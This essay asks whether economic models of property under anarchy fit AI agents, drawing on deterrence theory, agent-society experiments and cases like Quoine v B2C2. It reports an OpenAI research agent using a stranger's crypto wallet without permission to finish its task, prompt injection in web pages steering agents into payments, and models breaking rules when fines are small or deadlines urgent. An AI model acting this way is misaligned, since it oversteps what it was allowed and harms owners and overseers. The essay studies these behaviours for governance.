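# Can human law enforce property among AI agents? Testing the anarchy assumption

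## What "no third-party enforcer" means in the models

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some of them hold or spend things of value, such as money in a payment account, tokens in a cryptocurrency wallet, computing power, passwords or data. Other people and other agents may try to get hold of these too. Economists have studied how self-interested parties behave in this position for several decades, mostly with wars, crime and weak states in mind. In their production-appropriation models, each party divides its resources between producing things and taking or guarding them. The simplest of these models assume that no court, police force or other outside authority protects anyone's property, a condition economists call anarchy.

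The assumption may not suit AI agents, because they operate in a world with courts, banks, cloud companies and identity checks, though these do not reach every agent. Judging whether it fits requires knowing what it does in the models and what changes when a modeller relaxes it.

### The choice between producing and taking

Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist better known for his work on statistical methods, formally modeled the choice in 1954, in a few pages of a book on why some regions of the world are poorer than others. The University of Oslo's *Main research areas* says the book anticipated later research on rent-seeking, the effort to gain income without producing anything. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), names Haavelmo as the first economist to model the choice but says this work had no discernible impact. Herschel Grossman's *The Creation of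 Effective Property Rights* says several later authors reinvented Haavelmo's model. Grossman and Jack Hirshleifer led the revival, which began in the late 1980s.

All these models need a rule that turns effort into results. The effort goes by the name of arming, which here means any resources that a party spends on taking or guarding instead of producing, whether or not weapons come into it. The usual rule is the contest function. If party 1 spends g1 on arming and party 2 spends g2, party 1 wins with probability

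p = g1 / (g1 + g2)

and party 2 wins otherwise. A party that spends 30 against an opponent's 10 wins three times in four. If neither spends anything, each has an even chance. For parties who are indifferent to risk, p can equally well stand for the share of the prize that each receives, so the same function covers an outright seizure and a division under threat. It also describes lawsuits and lobbying, where the arms are lawyers and arguments.

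Many authors raise g1 and g2 to a power m, which measures how decisive a lead in arming is. A party that spends 30 against its rival's 10 wins 75% of the time at m = 1 and about 63% of the time at m = 0.5. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, argued that anarchy lasts only where decisiveness (m) is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum the parties need to survive. Otherwise it gives way to formless disorder or to a hierarchy. The calculations below use m = 1, the most common simplification. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions when they wrote their survey, so these models are better at showing the direction of an effect than its size.

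### No higher authority, so no binding promise to disarm

At the start of the third section of their survey, Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that relations between the parties are anarchic, meaning that, as with sovereign states, "there is no higher authority to which they must answer". Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, specifies that there are no laws, courts or police to enforce a contract from outside. At the opposite extreme, property is perfectly secure and nobody has any use for arms.

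The assumption mainly means that nobody can enforce the parties' promises. Suppose two parties have 100 units of resources each, and both promise to spend nothing on arming. If both keep the promise, each produces and consumes 100. If one spends a single unit on arming while the other spends nothing, it is certain to win under the contest function, and it takes all 199 units that the two have produced. Each can foresee this. A contract to disarm would solve the problem if somebody could enforce it, but under anarchy the parties could enforce it only with the arms it is supposed to abolish, so both arm. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of production under anarchy, each spends half of its resources on arming when m = 1, and they end up with equal shares of a total half as large as it could have been.

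Two further results of that model go against ordinary economic intuition. First, if the parties start with 120 and 80 instead of 100 each, both still spend 50 on arming and expect to end up with 50, so insecurity wipes out the richer party's advantage, provided the gap in starting wealth is not too wide. Second, a more productive party arms less, because it gives up more output for every unit it diverts to arming. A party twice as productive as its rival wins only about 41% of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas acknowledge that both results weaken or disappear under more general assumptions about production, but the tendency for productivity to be a handicap in the struggle over output is fairly robust where nobody enforces property.

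Anarchy in this sense need not involve constant theft. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that parties can avoid conflict even when they meet only once. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications and considered the case where nobody buys weapons and every claim to property is fully secure. Good defences can make this possible without the state.

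Gonzalez's *The use of coercion in society* illustrates the separation with a numerical example. People divide their time between production, protection and predation. If protection and predation are equally effective and m = 1, everybody spends a quarter of their time on each of the last two and half on production, which is the same total waste as before. If protection is three times as effective as predation, they spend a sixth on each and two thirds on production, and each person keeps 75% of what they produce. No third party enforces property rights in either case, so a low rate of theft among some group of AI agents would not by itself prove that courts or banks are protecting them. The agents, or the people who run them, might be spending resources on effective protection of their own.

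### Partial enforcement and the security share

The literature allows for partial enforcement, although critics of applying these models to a world with working governments sometimes treat the anarchy assumption as all or nothing. *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012) presents a model in which laws, courts and police protect part of the parties' income and leave the rest open to a contest. Its stated purpose is to examine "partial but imperfect enforcement". Skaperdas and Vaidya's synthesis of the field, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (last revised April 2026), uses the same device in two places.

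The security share, σ (sigma), is the fraction of property that no one can win by arming. It ranges from 0, where all property is open to capture and the anarchy assumption holds in full, to 1, where enforcement is perfect.

In section 6 of their paper, Skaperdas and Vaidya give two parties a total income Y. A share σ of it is safe. If the parties fight over the rest, fighting destroys some of it, and only a fraction φ (phi) survives for the winner. Party A therefore expects its own safe income, plus p × φ(1 − σ)Y, minus what it spends on arming. An extra unit of arming costs A exactly one unit. The gain from it is the rise in p, which equals g2/(g1 + g2)², multiplied by the prize φ(1 − σ)Y. When both parties spend the same amount g, the rise in p comes to 1/(4g). Setting gain equal to cost gives the arming of each party:

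g = φ(1 − σ)Y / 4

Suppose Y is 200, half of it is safe, and fighting destroys nothing (φ = 1). Each party spends 25 on arming and ends up with 75. If fighting instead destroys 40% of the contested half, each party spends only 15 because there is less to win, but ends up poorer, with 65.

Instead of fighting, the parties can settle by dividing the contested income under a rule that gives a weight β (beta) to their relative arms and splits the rest evenly. Arming is then β(1 − σ)Y/4. If β = 0, arms don't affect the division, so nobody arms. Skaperdas and Vaidya call this a "cross-my-heart" society, a phrase they borrow from the economist Thomas Schelling. Such a norm can hold without an enforcer only if fighting destroys at least half of what is at stake. Where fighting destroys less, β must be at least 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ)), or one of the parties will do better by arming and fighting. With φ =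 0.8 the minimum is 0.2; with φ = 0.98 it is 0.72. A digital token taken without consent usually arrives intact. If φ is close to 1 for money and tokens, norms of fair division can replace only a small part of what an enforcer does.

Section 4 of the same paper also uses σ, this time for the secure share of oil-bearing land that two groups inside a country compete for. When the country trades at a given world price, each group's arming is proportional to both that price and the amount of insecure land. A higher oil price can therefore leave the country worse off, because the extra arming uses up more than the country gains from trade. By the same reasoning, a higher price for any valuable input that parties can seize, such as computing power, would give them more reason to fight over it, other things equal.

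To explain where σ comes from, Garfinkel and colleagues let the parties pay for better institutions before the contest begins. Each party compares the cost with its own saving on arming and ignores its rival's equal saving, so together they invest too little. The shortfall grows with the number of contestants. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents or their owners would build adequate enforcement for themselves, even though all of them would gain from it.

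### A worked example with production

In the formula above total income is fixed. The following illustration, which comes from none of the papers cited, adds production, so that arming visibly reduces what there is to share. Two parties have R = 100 each. Each splits its resources between arming, g, and output, R − g. Each keeps a share σ of its own output whatever happens. The remaining share of both outputs goes into a contest, which destroys nothing. Party 1 therefore expects

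σ(R − g1) + p(1 − σ)(2R − g1 − g2), with p = g1/(g1 + g2).

Multiplying this out, and using the fact that p(g1 + g2) is simply g1, turns it into

σR + p(1 − σ)2R − g1.

This has the same form as Skaperdas and Vaidya's expression with φ = 1 and Y = 2R. An extra unit of arming costs one unit and, when both parties spend g, brings in (1 − σ)2R/(4g). Setting the two equal gives

g = (1 − σ)R / 2.

At σ = 0 the result is R/2, which matches Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of pure anarchy.

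| Security share σ | Arming per party | Output per party | Gain from breaking a pact to disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 95 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last column shows what a party gains by breaking a promise to disarm. If both parties disarm, each has 100. If one instead arms slightly, it keeps its own output and captures the insecure part of the other's, so it gains (1 − σ)R. Better enforcement steadily reduces both this gain and the amount of arming, but neither reaches zero until σ reaches 1.

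That last feature depends on how one models enforcement. Grossman discusses a version in which legal institutions add a fixed amount to each owner's defence. If that amount is large enough relative to the property at stake, nobody challenges even an owner who spends nothing on protection. A large enough fixed cost of attempting a seizure has the same effect. So an enforcer who is far from perfect may still prevent all seizures, which the smooth decline in the table would not suggest.

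Arming also increases with the number of parties. With n identical parties, each spends (1 − σ)R(n − 1)/n on arming. Under anarchy, ten parties would each spend 90 of their 100. At σ = 0.9 they would each spend 9, nearly twice what each would spend if there were two. Operators can start new copies of a software agent cheaply, so the two-party case may well understate the waste among AI agents for any given σ.

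### Taking and arming among AI agents

Taking here means gaining control of another's money, computing power, accounts or data without consent. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes a small real case from 26 June 2026. An internal research model at OpenAI was assigned to update a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees for testing it on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. After failing to get free tokens, the agent used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real-world value, but the case is still close to what the models describe because the agent took them to get on with its task.

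People can also take an owner's property by manipulating the owner's agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate visiting AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This technique, called prompt injection, exploits language models' difficulty in distinguishing the material they read from the instructions they should follow. An owner who would not be fooled by such a page may still lose money if their agent is.

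Computing power and credentials can also be stolen. An agent, or a person using one, could run jobs on a stranger's cloud account and leave the stranger with the bill, or copy a password or access key and use it to reach whatever it protects. Data fits the models less well than money does, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The victim's loss need not equal the thief's gain, and returning the copy does little to undo the harm.

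Arming covers the effort that both sides put into taking and protecting property. A would-be taker spends computing time searching for poorly protected wallets, testing passwords or writing pages that mislead other agents. An owner spends it on screening what an agent reads, limiting what the agent may pay out and storing keys where the agent cannot reach them. These precautions count as arming, not as part of σ, because they use up the owner's resources, which could have gone into production. Grossman similarly argues that even in a country with an advanced legal system, locking their doors is probably the most important thing people do to secure their property. Protection counts toward σ when it comes from a third-party enforcer, meaning anyone outside the dispute who can protect, freeze or return property, or punish a taker. Courts are third-party enforcers, and so are banks that refuse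 suspicious transfers.

Today's agents hold property for principals, the people or companies on whose behalf they act. When somebody drains a wallet that an agent manages, the principal bears the loss and can call a bank, complain to the police or hire a lawyer. That alone makes σ = 0 a poor starting point for many agents. But Gonzalez, reviewing research on poorer and post-communist economies, notes that the legal security of property often diverges from its effective security, the protection people actually get, and that effective security varies remarkably between people under the same laws. There is no reason to expect less variation among AI agents, some of which spend from a company's bank account while others may run on rented servers under a false name. It is therefore more useful to ask how large σ is for different agents.

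## When the threat of a penalty stops an agent from taking

Third-party enforcers can protect property by blocking a taking (prevention) or by returning the property or punishing the taker afterwards (redress). Courts mostly provide redress. Redress makes property more secure in advance only if would-be takers expect it and hold back, so its value to owners depends on how takers weigh an immediate gain against a possible later penalty.

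### A test for when taking pays

The economist Gary Becker gave this problem its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He argued that people commit an offence when they expect to gain from it, given the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Catching offenders is expensive and collecting fines is cheap, so a government can save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell survey the implications in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). If enforcers catch one offender in four, a fine of four times the harm makes the expected fine equal to the harm. But people cannot pay more than they own, so their wealth limits the fine.

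Shavell had already examined that ceiling in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof party has too few seizable assets to pay what a court orders. Someone who owns 10,000 and might cause a loss of 100,000 risks only the 10,000, so they have too little reason to be careful. They also have little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses they would not otherwise have to pay.

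The following inequality combines these ideas, though none of the three works states it in this form. For a taker who considers only expected money, taking pays when

G > q · d · min(rG + F, W)

G is the gain from the taking, and q is the chance that an enforcer identifies and can reach the principal. A principal whom the enforcer reaches must return a share r of the gain and pay an added penalty F. The enforcer cannot collect more than W, the principal's seizable wealth. The factor d, between 0 and 1, discounts a penalty that arrives late.

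Suppose G = 100, r = 1, F = 200 and d = 1. A principal whom the enforcer reaches then owes 300.

| Chance of reaching the principal (q) | Seizable wealth (W) | Amount collected if reached | Expected cost | Does taking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | No |
| 0.6 | 120 | 120 | 72 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | Yes |

If the principal has enough wealth to cover the full penalty, taking breaks even at q = G / (d(rG + F)), which here is 100/300, or one third. A delay that halves the weight of the penalty (d = 0.5) doubles the break-even chance to two thirds. If the principal can't cover the full penalty, the break-even chance is G/(dW). For the principal with 120, that is 0.83 without delay (d = 1). For a principal with less than 100 in seizable wealth, no value of q is high enough to make taking unprofitable.

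A larger penalty would help in only one of the two cases in which taking pays. At q = 0.1, raising F from 200 to 900 brings the expected cost up to 100, the break-even point, and uses up all of the principal's 1,000. For the principal with 120, a larger penalty changes nothing, because the enforcer already collects everything the principal has. If the enforcer only makes takers return what they took (r = 1 and F = 0), the expected cost is below the gain unless redress is both certain and immediate.

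Limited wealth also weakens deterrence against repeated taking, which software agents make easy. The principal in the first row of the table would expect to lose from a single taking. But suppose this principal's agents carry out seven such takings at once and move the proceeds out of reach, and that a single investigation would uncover all seven. The principal would owe 2,100 if caught but can lose only 1,000, so the expected cost is 600 against a gain of 700.

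The test covers only monetary penalties. Prison can deter a person who has no assets to seize, which is partly why Polinsky and Shavell treat it as a supplement to fines. It may therefore work on a human principal. It has no close counterpart for an agent, because a principal who can start another copy loses little when one is switched off.

### The principal's response

Today's agents generally have no wealth, so a person or company has to pay any fine, and liability rules determine which one. Some principals intend the taking and can apply the test directly. A possible penalty can also make precautions worth paying for when the principal doesn't intend the taking, as when OpenAI's research model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to continue its task.

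Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of taking something during a year's work, its principal would gain nothing from the taking, and a spending limit would cut the chance to 2%. With the three expected costs in the table, the limit saves the principal 14.4, 5.8 or 2.4. If the limit costs 10 to set up and run, only the principal who is both wealthy and fairly easy to reach will buy it.

Principals can influence whether their agents obey the law through the model they choose and the instructions they give it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. Across several wordings of the rule and levels of enforcement, the least compliant model chose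 a certified supplier 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked raised one model's compliance under pressure from employees by 76 percentage points and another's by only 7. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted how compliant a model would be, so a principal who wants a compliant agent has to test models for compliance.

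A principal can also insure against what an agent does. Judgment-proof principals have little reason to buy such insurance, but the law could require it. Shavell analysed this remedy in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005). Compulsory insurance strengthens the incentive to take care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly, but it can weaken that incentive if they cannot. For AI agents, insurers would probably need to inspect spending limits, permissions and activity logs to judge how careful a customer is.

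All this assumes that principals can control their agents once they have a reason to. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts they can do so reliably. The usual ways to keep human employees and representatives in line are well-designed incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these might not work for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to assign liability. For the test, this means the fine may reach the right person and still change little, because that person doesn't know which precaution would have prevented the taking.

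Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a startup founder who has three unsupervised agents do market research, design a product and pitch to investors. One agent may breach websites' terms of service, another may infringe patents, and the third may mislead investors. The agents are not legal persons, and holding the founder liable for their conduct could be difficult. Kolt nevertheless calls such agents de facto subjects of law, because their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, whether or not anyone is likely to be held liable. When liability is unlikely, lawful conduct has to come from the agent itself.

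### Whether the agent responds to penalties

An agent can respond to a penalty that would fall on someone else. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever this serves the principal's interests. If its principal would have to pay for the damage, a competent henchman has a reason to avoid wrongs that others can easily detect and trace. In effect, it applies the deterrence test on its principal's behalf, and it will take property when q or W is low enough.

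Some of the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested behaved much like this. Choosing an uncertified supplier broke the rule but saved the company $2,400. In one condition the instructions mentioned a fine of $2,400 and an "unlikely" audit, and in another a fine of $7,200 and a "likely" one. With a $7,200 fine, breaking the rule saves money on average only if the chance of a fine is below one third. When the instructions stated the rule as a command, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time in the $7,200 condition and 34% of the time in the $2,400 condition.

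The test predicts both of those results, but it does not predict that the same model complied every time when the instructions mentioned no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. When a fine is stated, an agent can treat it as the price of breaking the rule. Five of the twelve models still complied every time when the instructions combined a command with the small fine. But for some agents, weak enforcement can be worse than none, which the inequality does not allow for.

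Evidence of enforcement against others greatly increased compliance in some models. When the instructions stated the rule less forcefully and described weak enforcement, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Adding that another company had received a fine raised this to 92%. Under the same weak wording and enforcement, a request with an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or below.

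### Building agents to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should require certain agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. Such an agent would have a general disposition to obey the law, whether or not it expected to be caught. The proposal draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who distinguished the threat of punishment from designs that make misconduct difficult, as a speed bump makes it difficult to drive fast. People can build compliance into AI agents because they design them.

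The proposal has precedents in existing law. A human agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions and is personally liable for carrying them out. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Directors who deliberately cause a company to break the law breach their duties. O'Keefe and colleagues want to impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. They consider the case strongest where agents exercise government power, and are unsure when private principals should face the same requirement.

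One objection is that many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, and these concepts may not apply to software. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that judges and juries could infer an agent's attitude to the law from the circumstances, much as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for corporations. They add that the problem often doesn't matter, because an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not it can form intent. The reply works fairly well for taking, which depends on the owner's consent, though an agent may still misjudge whether a shared account or a vaguely worded permission amounts to consent.

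Another difficulty is that legislators wrote existing laws with people in mind. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that an action that is harmless when humans do it can be damaging when AI systems do it at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. They expect that the law may need amending. This limits what obedience can achieve, but it matters less for the prohibition of theft than for detailed market rules. O'Keefe and colleagues would give priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and would allow agents to run some legal risk where the law is unclear.

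In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the proposal, one participant argued that the proposal was redundant because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it in pursuit of their objectives. Property disputes strengthen that reply because the people involved want different things, and an agent that perfectly serves its principal's preferences may have no reason not to take from a stranger's wallet.

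The harder problem is getting principals to use such agents. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a market for AI henchmen, and a thief would prefer one. They suggest fines and liability for people who develop or use henchmen, proof of lawfulness before deployment in high-stakes settings, and technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. The proposal still needs enforcement, but it shifts part of it from the taker to the developer, who is usually much easier to find and has far more to lose. This should work best for models that developers run on their own servers. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove the disposition, leaving only the ordinary threat of a penalty.

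### Experiments that add an enforcer

Some researchers have put enforcers into simulated groups of agents to see what changes. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) provide the theory for one such experiment. They argue that training and instructions cannot guarantee good conduct, and that designers should set up rules, monitoring and sanctions that make compliance each agent's best response.

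*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, reports the test. Pairs of language-model agents ran competing firms that sold two products over many rounds. Such firms can raise their profits by tacitly dividing the market, each specialising in one product. The researchers compared no governance, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and an automated regulator that issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspensions. Their condition for deterrence is pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a sanction, S its expected size and Δπ the extra profit from collusion. This condition has the same structure as the test above, without the limit on wealth.

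Each regime had 90 runs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with the regulator. The regulator reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. It did so by fining firms often, 427 times across its 90 runs, so the rules alone do not explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that some agents adjust to penalties that are actually imposed. However, its conditions were favourable to enforcement, because the regulator saw every firm's output and deducted fines directly from profits. The experiment also measured collusion rather than the taking of property.

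Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, placed ten agents, all running the same Grok model, in a simulated town where they could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. One of their four studies compared a town without enforcement, two in which a proven report led to a sanction, and one in which the software refused every criminal action. In one of the towns with sanctions, the chance of proving a report matched the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. In the other, a signed record of every action made proof certain. The table gives totals for five runs of three simulated days each.

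| Condition | Crimes | Crimes excluding the worst offender | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Criminal actions refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without. An agent called Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed most of it. Among the other nine agents, crime fell by about half with uncertain proof and by about three quarters with certain proof. With only five runs per condition, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a penalty deters some agents and not others, depending on the goals in their instructions.

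Few victims reported crimes in that study because they had to walk to a police station, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report from anywhere in the next one. With uncertain proof, 42% of reports were established and agents committed 154 crimes over five two-day runs, compared with 92% and 118 crimes with certain proof. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. This study had no condition without enforcement, but that condition in the earlier study produced about 13 crimes per simulated day, compared with 15 under uncertain proof and 12 under certain proof here. The results therefore give little sign that sanctions lowered total crime.

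A rough calculation by the researchers helps to explain why. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210, so the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the chance of punishment was above 38%. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points when every report led to proof and 34 when proof was uncertain, both less than the gain. The chance of punishment, q, is the product of the probabilities of several steps, so perfect evidence cannot make up for failure at another step.

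*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studies taking that happens during ordinary trade. Eighteen agents bartered goods for 200 rounds, and any of them could accept a delivery and give nothing in return. The researchers gradually added agents programmed to cheat. Honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points with communication alone, 852 with a court that heard complaints, and 685 when agents could pay to punish one another. An automatic regulator with escalating fines raised the average slightly above communication alone, to 1,288. Honest agents earned the most, 1,556, with a mediator that guaranteed both sides of an exchange.

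Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. Their experiment is a weak test of deterrence, because the cheats were programmed to cheat whatever the penalty. They also ran each condition only once. Even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, agents earned 206 points with the court and 318 without it. The researchers blame the filing fee and the fines for invalid complaints, which discouraged agents from using the court. That would explain earnings close to those without a court, but hardly earnings a third lower. The court's payments may be part of the reason. A guilty agent lost 5 points, while the victim paid a fee of 1 and received 3, so every successful complaint reduced the group's total by 3 points.

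The enforcer was honest in all of these comparisons. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one run the platform. When that organisation was honest, no crimes occurred. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports it had filed against others. The same cheating achieved nothing when the other organisations checked each action for themselves using a shared record. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that record and all three designed its rule system, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

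These simulations leave out most of what makes courts slow and uncertain. The software has a fixed list of agents, so an enforcer that proves a case knows whom to punish, and the software deducts the fine at once from a balance the agent cannot hide. Nobody has to find the person behind an account or collect a debt in another country. The designers set most of q, d and W and observe how agents behave under those settings. The simulations also have no principals who pay the fines and can respond by restricting or replacing an agent. A real owner who had paid for Anchor's first few sanctions would have had good reason to rewrite its profile.

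## Whose property it is and who answers for the agent

A court cannot return property until somebody shows a right to it, and it cannot order payment until the claimant names a defendant. An AI agent cannot currently fill either role, because it cannot own a wallet, bring a claim or owe damages. When one agent drains a wallet that another agent manages, the law treats this as a dispute between their principals. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, likewise treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent.

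The owner's claim can still fail if the thing taken does not count as property, if a court treats the transfer as one the owner agreed to, or if the owner sues someone who is not legally responsible.

### Tokens, accounts and computing time

English law traditionally divided personal property into two classes. Things in possession are objects people can hold, such as a car. Things in action are rights people can enforce only by suing, such as a debt. Money in a bank account is a thing in action, because the bank owes it to the customer. A bitcoin fits neither class, since nobody can hold it and nobody owes it. The High Court in London treated bitcoin as property anyway in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), but another court could have disagreed.

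Parliament reduced that risk with the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, under which a thing, digital or not, isn't barred from being property merely because it falls outside both classes. The Act leaves judges to decide which assets qualify and what their owners can claim. One gap dates from *OBG v Allan* (2007), in which the House of Lords held that only tangible things can be the subject of conversion, the usual civil claim against someone who treats another's goods as their own.

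Whether something counts as property matters most when the taker is poor. An owner can often claim the asset itself, even from someone who received it later, without sharing it with the taker's other creditors. Someone who is only owed damages competes with those creditors for whatever the taker has left. Ownership can therefore partly make up for the taker's lack of wealth, as long as the asset still exists and someone can find it.

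An online account mostly gives its holder contractual rights against the company that runs it, and the terms often forbid transfers. Someone who loses a cloud account to a thief usually has to ask the provider to restore it.

Computing time is harder still, because the taker uses it up. In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned a graduate student's grand larceny conviction for unauthorised use of a university computer. The court held that a person could not steal the use of a computer under the law of the time. Virginia's legislature then changed the law to make computer time property. Data raises a similar difficulty. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who had obtained an examination paper in advance, intending to return it, had not stolen the information in it.

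Computer-misuse laws fill much of this gap by prohibiting the break-in, whatever the intruder takes. The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. A claim under it depends more on who gained access to the computer than on who owned what, and it is difficult to say who gained access when an agent carries out the actions.

### Quoine v B2C2: consent given by a program

Owning property does not help someone who has agreed to hand it over, and programs can make such agreements for their owners. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades that programs had made without anyone knowing.

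Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, so the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the available offers dwindled.

Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software ran with minimal human involvement. When B2C2's software found too few orders to calculate a price, it used a fallback that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set at 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a market rate of about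 0.04.

The programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which was normally worth about 12.4 bitcoin. When Quoine noticed the next day, it cancelled the trades and reversed the transfers, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. The company pointed to a risk statement on its website, which said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that their terms had changed. The statement would not have covered these trades anyway, since both programs had done what they were set up to do.

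Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. Quoine asked the trial judge to imagine the traders meeting in person on the floor of an exchange, where anyone would have noticed the absurd price. The judge found this artificial and instead considered what Boonen had known and intended when writing the software. Boonen knew that the program would quote a price of 10 bitcoin if the other offers ran out, but he had not thought there was a real possibility of anyone paying it. He had included the price mainly to keep the software running. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister.

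Four of the five appeal judges upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. They also lengthened the period over which the programmer's knowledge counts, which now runs from the time of programming until the contract is formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. A court should ask whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and acted to take advantage of this. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the prices.

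B2C2 won only in part. The trial judge left damages for a later hearing and refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The appeal court rejected the trial judge's finding that Quoine held customers' coins on trust, and left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust at all.

The case limits what third-party enforcement can achieve among trading agents. Quoine was technically able to undo the trades but had no legal right to do so, and a platform that wants that right has to put it in its terms and tell its users. The case also shows that economists and courts define taking differently. When one agent profits from another's blunder, the law may not count the profit as taking, so the only protection for the losing agent's owner is to spend money on a better agent, which counts as arming in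 the models.

The majority's test may also suit AI agents poorly. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and the court treated this as significant. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the doctrine applies when a program is not deterministic and no human is involved in the decision. An agent built on a language model can adopt a pricing strategy that no programmer considered. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, then the less the programmer foresaw, the harder it is for the other side to undo the bargain. Mance's approach avoids this problem, but it requires judges to decide which prices are too strange to enforce.

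### Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters the website

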